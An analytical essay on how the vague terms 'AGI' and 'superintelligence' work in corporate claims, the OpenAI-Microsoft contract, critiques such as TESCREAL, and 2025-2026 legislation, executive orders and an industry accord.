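OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the company is "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI alone had at least two definitions of AGI, so a reader might wrongly assume that there is one traditional understanding and that they share it. In OpenAI's Charter, AGI means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under an agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

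A system could meet the Charter's definition and still earn very little, for example if competitors sold something similar at a low price. The problem here is ambiguity, since the profit test isn't especially vague. OpenAI used one word with a public definition and a private one, and outsiders who knew only the Charter had no reason to ask which one OpenAI meant.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept disagreement about what a word means. They cite the argument that "privacy" benefits from being a contested concept, because people can rethink what it requires as technology changes. Disagreement does harm when people don't notice it and so never discuss which goal is worth pursuing.

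They claim that the vast majority of references to AGI fall into this trap by repeating other people's claims uncritically, but they give no count. Mistakes that we can check are better evidence. For example, the review of forecasting methods gave the dates for one definition of HLMI alongside the wording of another. If specialists can mix up definitions, newspaper readers probably can too, though nobody seems to have measured how many people assume that "AGI" has an agreed meaning.

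### From a modest sense to a grand one

A word with several senses can make a bad argument look valid:

1. AGI is nearly here.
2. AGI will cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy.
3. We will therefore soon have the cures and the energy.

The first claim is plausible if "AGI" means a system that does a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The second, which resembles a prediction by Hassabis, requires a system that can do science far better than we can. Switching between these meanings is a mistake called equivocation, because the conclusion follows only if "AGI" means the same thing in both claims. If it does, at least one of the claims is much harder to believe.

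Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote a speech that comes close to equivocation. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, helped announce Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure. He said AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would come after it and solve problems nobody had thought we could solve. He called this the beginning of "our golden age". Son used two terms, so he didn't strictly equivocate. But he said "soon" only about AGI and promised the solutions only from superintelligence, so a listener could easily come away expecting the solutions soon.

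*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, finds a similar contrast in what OpenAI has told the public. Altman has said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", while the company has said that AGI could "elevate humanity" and turbocharge the global economy. Belsunces thinks this ambiguity is deliberate. It may be, but the statements come from different occasions and are compatible if AGI changes little at first and a great deal later.

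Critics of AGI can make the same mistake. Hanna and Bender argue that belief in AGI leads people to expect computers to solve social problems. Their examples include a suggestion by California's governor about traffic and homelessness, but by their own account he was talking about "AI". A city can use ordinary software to time its traffic lights without anyone believing in AGI.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in scientific papers when researchers use an everyday word for a technical result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a 2022 paper that saw evidence of "imagination" in a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context. The model may well have had this ability, but most people would expect imagination to include inventing a story or picturing a place they have never seen.

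### Claims that no result could refute

In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. Since "superintelligence" has no agreed threshold either, people could still disagree in 2040 about whether he was right.

A vague definition of AGI does more damage than an uncertain date. A forecaster can reasonably be unsure of the date and express that with probabilities, as Legg did in 2011 when he estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. One such forecast can't be proved wrong, but we could check a hundred of them to see whether about half came true. We could do this only if we knew what counted as AGI.

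Belsunces calls this kind of promise "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment when a product arrives and works less well than people had hoped. Deep hype concerns a transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so it can continue for decades without clearly failing. Belsunces contrasts this with technologies that have a definite purpose, such as insulin. A batch of insulin that doesn't lower patients' blood sugar has clearly failed.

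The argument over "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 had a similar problem. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More tests could not have settled this unless the two sides had first agreed on which results would count as failure.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues connect this problem to a confusion between exploratory research, which looks for interesting patterns, and confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made beforehand. Suppose a team tries a new model on 50 tasks, finds that it does surprisingly well on ten, and reports these as evidence of progress towards AGI. The ten results may be real and worth studying. But if the team never said how many successes it expected, or on which tasks, we can't tell what result would have counted against its claim.

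People who deny that AGI has arrived can protect their view in the same way, by setting a higher standard whenever a machine meets the old one. Vinyals admits that he would once have called today's models AGI. He may have learned something about what intelligence requires, since he can name abilities the models lack. But if people don't write down their standard in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether they raised it because they learned something or because they wanted to protect their view.

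We can establish this kind of harm without a survey, because no experiment can test a claim that no possible observation would count against. We don't know how much research would have been better if the researchers had avoided the word.

### Values that look like technical choices

*Unsocial Intelligence* calls "intelligence" a thick concept, the philosophical term for a concept that both describes something and evaluates it. "Healthy" is another example. A doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and also saying it is in a good state. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, even if they think they are only choosing what to measure.

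DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", for example, leaves out physical tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that the scheme's designers didn't explain why, and that physical tasks seem no harder to test. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing a machine by asking it to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could reach DeepMind's top level without being able to do this. The designers may have had a practical reason for leaving out physical tasks, but someone who cares for an elderly parent might consider the missing abilities important.

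A more precise definition doesn't solve this problem and may even hide it. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Anyone with access to the accounts could check the result. But using this test means treating making money as the ability that matters most, and a machine that was excellent at teaching children to read might fail.

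In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition is neutral about which abilities we value, but we have to say which ones we value to explain why a high score matters.

These choices are visible in the definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* also claims that the choices influence which systems companies build. This is plausible, since engineers tend to improve whatever they measure, but companies might have concentrated on software anyway because it is cheaper to develop than robots.

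### Does "AGI" bring transhumanist aims into research?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more serious charge in 2024. They argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement. They also think its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument.

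"TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements or sets of beliefs:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world
- cosmism, the hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through the universe and remake it
- rationalism, here meaning a community that tries to improve human reasoning and formed around the website LessWrong
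- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good
- longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets out their historical evidence, some of which concerns ideas. The biologist Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence.

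Other evidence concerns people and money. Goertzel called his own aim "transhuman AGI". The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Hassabis approached Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel then invested in DeepMind too. Companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, provided $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding.

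This is good evidence that transhumanists and people close to them helped to name, organise and fund the pursuit of AGI. It is weaker evidence that using the word leads others to adopt their aims. Gubrud first used the term to warn about war, and McCarthy and Nilsson wanted much the same kind of machine without transhumanist goals. A programmer can work on "AGI" without wanting to upload human minds. Gebru and Torres allow for this. As Globaia explains, many researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and the criticism is of the people who set the goals and fund the work.

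Their argument from eugenics also needs more support than a history of the ideas. We can't learn from Huxley's career whether a language model treats people unfairly, and a model could do so because of its training data even if its makers had no connection with transhumanism. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, uses the same method against the critics by tracing their rhetoric to Christian and political debates of the early and mid-20th century. Even if both histories are accurate, neither shows that the people who inherited the ideas are wrong.

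Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that doesn't depend on this history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point under the name "Generality Debt". Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce nonsense that sounded authoritative.

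Users found Galactica's faults without a definition of AGI. Testers can't try every task a system might attempt, but they can check whether it invents references or gives instructions for making a poison. The words "and more" did mislead people about what Galactica could do. A clear list of intended uses would have helped, whatever Meta called the model.

### Replies to the charge

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label "TESCREAL" is useful for identifying assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI is one of the most important technologies for our future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who don't seem to agree about much, though a medieval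 peasant would notice some shared beliefs, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is often about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will prioritize it over climate change even if they care only about people alive today.

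Some transhumanists have replied too. James Hughes, who runs the IEET, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and later discussed the acronym on the podcast Bungacast (*Are we living in fast times*, 2025). They accuse the critics of combining different philosophies into one reactionary plot, and want the political left to develop its own futurism. But Gebru and Torres can explain the overlaps without a plot. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and did early work on what became longtermism.

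A better question is how common the overlaps are. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R.U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, asks Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle. A survey could help answer this by asking AGI researchers and their funders about each of the seven ideologies separately. Without one, "TESCREAL" risks creating its own illusion of consensus. *Unsocial Intelligence*, which also criticises talk about AGI, warns that sceptics may think their target is more uniform than it is.

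### Who gains from an undefined goal?

Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology executives raise billions and avoid accountability. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and it later became central to their marketing.

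Belsunces explains how a vague goal could attract money. One investor might expect AGI to reduce wages, another might expect new medicines, and a government might want a military advantage. All three can support the same company. If the medicines don't appear, the company can talk more about office work without admitting that AGI has failed. Belsunces cites earlier research on hype that found technologies with generic uses produce more varied expectations.

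This shows how companies could benefit, but not that investors invested because the goal was vague. Belsunces calls the paper theoretical, and it relies on a selection of public statements, not interviews with investors. ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months, was also a good reason to invest in OpenAI, even for someone who had never heard of AGI. And when Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake, it and OpenAI reportedly chose a profit figure instead of relying on the vague word.

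Some of Belsunces's other claims are doubtful. Belsunces writes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development came six days after Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, but also dates the letter to 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the hearing. More importantly, Belsunces states that AGI is "not technically feasible". We need a definition of AGI to judge this claim, just as we do when someone announces that AGI has arrived.

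### How a loose word can help

People can cooperate without agreeing on exactly what they are working with. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how in a 1989 study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley. They introduced the term "boundary objects" for things that are flexible enough for each group's needs "yet robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites" (quoted in *Towards Reference Architectures for Trustworthy Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021).

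For example, hikers and biologists might use the same outline map of a valley. The hikers mark campsites on their copies, and the biologists mark where each species lives. A biologist can ask a hiker to look for a salamander beside a particular stream even if neither understands the other's symbols. Star and Griesemer described boundary objects as "weakly structured in common use" and strongly structured at each site, according to *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019). Here, the shared outline has few details, and each group adds the ones it needs.

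A loose word can also work as an umbrella term that brings scattered people together. Researchers on vision, language and robotics often use different methods, but under the name "artificial intelligence" they share university departments and sources of funding. "AGI" brought people together in the same way on a smaller scale. Goertzel acknowledges that the term has no broadly accepted precise definition, but says its various meanings are closely related. Wang thinks intelligence depends on working with limited resources, and Hutter's measure doesn't account for them, yet both wrote for the book that popularised the term. If the editors had insisted on one exact definition, they might have lost one of these contributors.

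Belsunces describes this same flexibility as a source of hype. A new field has few results to show, so it has to attract people with promises, and a broad promise will interest more people. Whether this is good depends largely on whether the research turns out to be worthwhile.

Scientists also often need a word before they can define it well. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, so a precise definition then would probably have been wrong. Biologists used the word to explain the results of breeding experiments, which in turn helped them refine their idea of a gene.

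But some words turn out to name more than one thing. Chemists discovered in the 19th century that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "AGI" could also turn out to cover several things. If learning, reasoning, memory and practical skill improve together in machines, researchers may eventually find one property that explains them all, but if they improve separately, we may need several words. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which is some evidence that these abilities can improve separately.

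### Did the groups really cooperate?

A boundary object has to help people do something together, so a word doesn't qualify just because people use it in different ways. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) notes that Star herself later worried about people applying the idea to anything open to interpretation.

A vague term doesn't always help the different communities that use it coordinate their work. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) gives the example of "resilience" in sustainability research, which failed to do so because the communities' understandings of it didn't overlap in important ways.

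The AGI research community passes this test fairly well. Its members disagreed about what intelligence is, but most of them wanted systems that could handle problems nobody had prepared them for. That was enough agreement for them to produce a book and judge one another's papers at conferences. Thiel's investment in DeepMind may be another example of cooperation, although Gebru and Torres cite it as evidence of ideological influence. An investor and a founder can agree that the next few years of research are worth funding without agreeing about the Singularity. We can't be sure how much the term "AGI" contributed, because "human-level AI" was also available and might have worked as well.

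Cooperation was less successful when people had to decide whether to slow down. Many people who were trying to build AGI signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk signed it and founded an AI company, xAI, three months later. But we can't blame this on the vagueness of "AGI", because the letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is a much clearer limit. The signatories could understand the request and still have strong reasons to keep working.

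"AGI" is more like "resilience" when companies, writers on AI risk and the public all use it. An executive may be thinking of profits, a writer on AI risk of machines that escape human control, and an office worker of losing their job. One system could bring about any of these without the others, so an announcement that matters to one of these people may give the other two little reason to react.

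They also have no common definition to consult. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* recommends that engineers keep one official version of a shared document in circulation. ISO/IEC has published a definition of AGI, but notes that people often use the term to mean something much stronger. Engineers who work from different versions of a design will usually find out when the parts don't fit, but a company and a government could use "AGI" in different senses for years and find out only when the company announces that it has built AGI.

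## What happened when the words entered contracts, law and diplomacy?

When a contract or law uses one of these terms, somebody has to decide what counts as an example of it. Most of the people who wrote such documents eventually avoided that decision. OpenAI and Microsoft tried three ways of deciding when AGI had been achieved, then dropped the question from their contract. European lawmakers chose a different term. The US government adopted "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, but for now the term means AI of any kind.

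### The AGI clause

When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, but only to technology from before AGI. OpenAI reserved AGI itself for its nonprofit parent. The arrival of AGI could therefore have cost Microsoft the most valuable thing OpenAI ever made, and the two companies changed the way of deciding several times:

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | By what standard |
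|---|---|---|
| Original terms | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The Charter's definition |
| 2023 terms, according to press reports | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts confirmed it | A definition the companies did not publish |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None |

The Charter's wording could not settle whether a system was AGI, because "most economically valuable work" can mean most hours or most wages. OpenAI stood to gain from a loose reading and Microsoft from a strict one, and each could have held its reading honestly. Bostrom told TRT World that, from a practical point of view, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to cut its obligations to Microsoft. This was nearly accurate as a description of the original terms.

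In the version that Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* takes from earlier press reports, the profit test concerned what the systems *could* earn. Someone would therefore still have had to forecast sales, although the test looks much more exact. If one accountant forecast profits of $120 billion and another $80 billion, the companies could have gone on arguing.

The panel, which the companies announced in October 2025, would have taken the final decision on AGI away from both of them. They also made less depend on that decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. A finding of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The announcement named no experts. Even independent experts might have disagreed, since one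 could require a general system to learn on the job while another accepted test scores. In a joint statement in February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Two months later, both were gone. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists, and OpenAI does not have to announce reaching AGI.

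The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the renegotiation was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which might have broken its contract with Microsoft. The companies were not prompted by having given up on defining AGI, but for the new terms they chose dates and a maximum payment, which can be applied without judging a system's intelligence.

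This meant that after April, OpenAI could claim AGI without affecting anyone's rights. When Brockman said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, reporters asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration. He replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the original terms, a formal declaration by the board might have ended Microsoft's access to GPT-6 Astra.

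His claim had no official consequences either. The US government's review of new models is voluntary, and the European Union does not check them before release, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left one of its own tests, GDPval, out of the launch materials. GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, so it is closer to the Charter's definition than the mathematics and puzzle tests OpenAI published. Tech Trenches accepts that a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, because the tasks are much shorter than real jobs. But if the Charter's definition had still determined who owned what, Microsoft's lawyers would surely have asked for the result.

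### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

By this time, several companies had switched from "AGI" to "superintelligence". Three of them added a reassuring adjective, and each of the three meant something different by "superintelligence".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its founding announcement promised "one goal and one product" but didn't define superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever described a system like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, which would know little at first but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This standard, like Chollet's, is based on the ability to learn. Bostrom's is based on performance, so Sutskever's system would not yet be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it would not outperform the best human doctor on its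 first day. It might become one if many copies learned different jobs and pooled what they had learned.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He described an assistant that knows its user well and helps them reach their goals, create things and be a better friend. His description covers who would control the system and what they would use it for, but not how far it would exceed human ability. A fairly ordinary assistant could do some of what he described. If Meta gave everyone a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the users might not be able to control it.

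Microsoft's version of "superintelligence" followed from its contract. Earlier terms had reportedly restricted Microsoft's pursuit of AGI, but the October 2025 agreement allowed it to work on AGI alone or with other partners. Nine days later, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wanted AI that serves people, stays within limits and tends to concentrate on particular fields, such as medicine. A system could therefore qualify by diagnosing illnesses far better than any doctor, even if it couldn't negotiate a treaty or prove a theorem. Bostrom requires superiority in practically every field, so by his definition this system would be narrow AI rather than superintelligence.

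Suleyman could succeed completely without building what Bostrom worried about. The announcement might still alarm a reader who knows the word "superintelligence" from Bostrom's book, and it might lead an investor to expect far more than a medical program.

### A call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, used "superintelligence" in a sense very close to Bostrom's. Its Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

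Its signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. They probably signed for different reasons, such as fear of extinction, unemployment or the power of technology companies. But because the definition appears beside the demand, they were less likely to misunderstand what they were all asking for than people who merely agree that "AGI" is dangerous.

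The definition would be hard to enforce. It describes how well a system performs, but the prohibition applies to development, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to use a company's plans, computing power or earlier models to judge whether a project was likely to produce superintelligence. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, the same gap OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to fill with a panel.

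Because of the word "significantly", building a machine only slightly better than the best humans would arguably still be legal, though many copies of it might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

### What lawmakers wrote

Pei Wang told TRT World that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Lawmakers don't have to, since a statute can give a word whatever meaning its purpose requires. But the word can then have a meaning that few people would expect without reading the statute.

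In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

The second feature is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, because a system that only equalled people in most domains could meet it. Bostrom doesn't require the other two. A machine that answered every scientific question far better than any human, but did nothing unless someone asked, could meet his definition of superintelligence but not the senators'. Their definition makes sense if the bill is meant to prevent loss of control, because a system could cause that without being far more intelligent than people.

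A later pair of bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on advanced AI until the government set up a safety review system. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and people who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence.

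Landes points out that the pause and the ban are separate proposals, and they also need separate tests. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which nobody considers superintelligent. A threshold that low may suit a temporary pause, but a permanent ban based on it would outlaw models that millions of people were using years ago.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". It defines these models as ones that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This closely resembles the broad ISO/IEC definition of AGI, but the Act's term lacks the associations of "AGI", so European officials can apply it to dozens of existing models without anyone reporting that AGI has arrived.

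"Significant generality" is still vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in 2025. As a rough guide, a model counts if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

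The Sanders and Casar bills and the EU Act use the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The EU Act requires developers above it to assess risks and report serious incidents, while the American bills would require them to stop.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order's opening section, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, describes today's technologies as far beyond what people imagined when the field was named. This sounds like a claim that machines have reached a new level.

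Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence", for now, as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that recommends films can therefore qualify as "Super Intelligence", although other definitions of superintelligence exclude it.

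The name change was largely meant to improve the technology's image. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes it as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Hindustan Times cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump said he had considered "extreme", "superior" and "supreme", but that "super is the best word of all and it's the simplest", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

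By Chalmers's test, an official can say the government uses super intelligence, and a critic can deny that superintelligence exists, without the two disagreeing about any machine. But the critic's meaning is older and much better known among specialists, and a member of the public who hears that a tax office sorts letters with "super intelligence" has no reason to look up section 3.

The order changes little in law. It binds only the executive branch and doesn't change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. However, it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal. None appears to have become public by early December.

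Only Congress could adopt such a definition, but doing so might have large effects. For example, a law might require agencies to list the AI they use. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with "Super Intelligence", defined to cover only the most advanced systems, an agency could stop listing a simple program that chooses whose benefit claims to investigate. People affected by that program would lose a protection because of a change that looked like rebranding.

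Trump has since tried to extend the term beyond the government. Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October he posted that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they use "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. Such a rule would also be strange for a regulator that is supposed to stop companies from exaggerating, because it would make a firm with a film recommendation system tell shareholders that it owned super intelligence.

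The new usage could make Ansari's proposal harder to discuss. A statute banning artificial superintelligence would presumably define the term, and judges would follow that definition. But voters might reasonably wonder why Congress wanted to ban something every government department was using.

### The accord and the dialogue

On the day of the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk, and Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft has a superintelligence team, but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and didn't sign.

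IANS quotes much of the one-page accord, and those passages contain no definition of "super intelligence". The commitments don't depend on one. They apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, and call for four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
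2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

The undefined word in the accord's title does little harm, because a company can hire an auditor without knowing whether its model is superintelligent. A more serious weakness is that the accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two auditors could both report that a company's controls were "operating as intended" after very different tests.

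The government has since added dates but no definitions. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but whether the minimum standards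 are adequate will be a matter of opinion until the companies publish them.

The word had entered diplomacy a few days before the order. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the United States, both sides had agreed to the term. China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, although Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

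Diplomats often let each side describe an agreement in its own words, and the difference in wording may be harmless here. If American officials use "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it, both names refer to talks about AI in general. The two governments could agree to meet without deciding whether any machine exceeds human intelligence.

The incident channel is a harder case, because officials may have to decide quickly whether to use it. Suppose an ordinary scheduling program, with no ability outside its job, shuts down a foreign port. It would count as super intelligence under Trump's order but fall far short of Bostrom's definition. An American official who knew the order would report the incident, but one who took the word in its older sense might think the channel was for something much more advanced.

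## Would more exact terms help?

More exact terms help when people have to agree on something definite, such as a bet, a contract or a law, but they help less in a general discussion of where AI is heading. Every replacement for "AGI" is still somewhat vague, and some have acquired several meanings.

There is no shortage of terms to choose from. In LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He sorted them into four kinds:

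| What the term describes | Example | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is like | Robust artificial intelligence | AI that applies what it knows to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult |
| How people would build it | Prosaic AGI | AGI that replicates human behaviour without needing new ideas about how intelligence works |
| What it changes | Strategic general-purpose technology | A technology that could create vast economic value and affect national security |
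| What it endangers | Frontier model, in one sense | A model with particular dangerous abilities |

"Frontier model" had at least three meanings by 2023. Some people meant a model with dangerous abilities, some meant one about as capable as the best existing models, and others meant one trained with a great deal of computing power. Even people who defined it by computing power disagreed about the threshold. One definition suggested 10²⁶ operations and another set it at 2 × 10²⁴, fifty times lower. Both figures are exact, but a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is a frontier model only under the second definition.

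An exact term can also pick out the wrong thing. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas therefore recommends asking what a definition is for. An engineer who wants to build advanced AI, a sociologist who studies its effects and an official who regulates it may need different definitions.

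### Terms for what AI does to the world

The term "transformative AI" was meant to avoid arguments about what counts as intelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, and wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a machine thinks like a person. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that terms such as "human-level AI" and "AGI" lead us to worry mostly about human-like or general systems. A collection of narrow programs might change society just as much.

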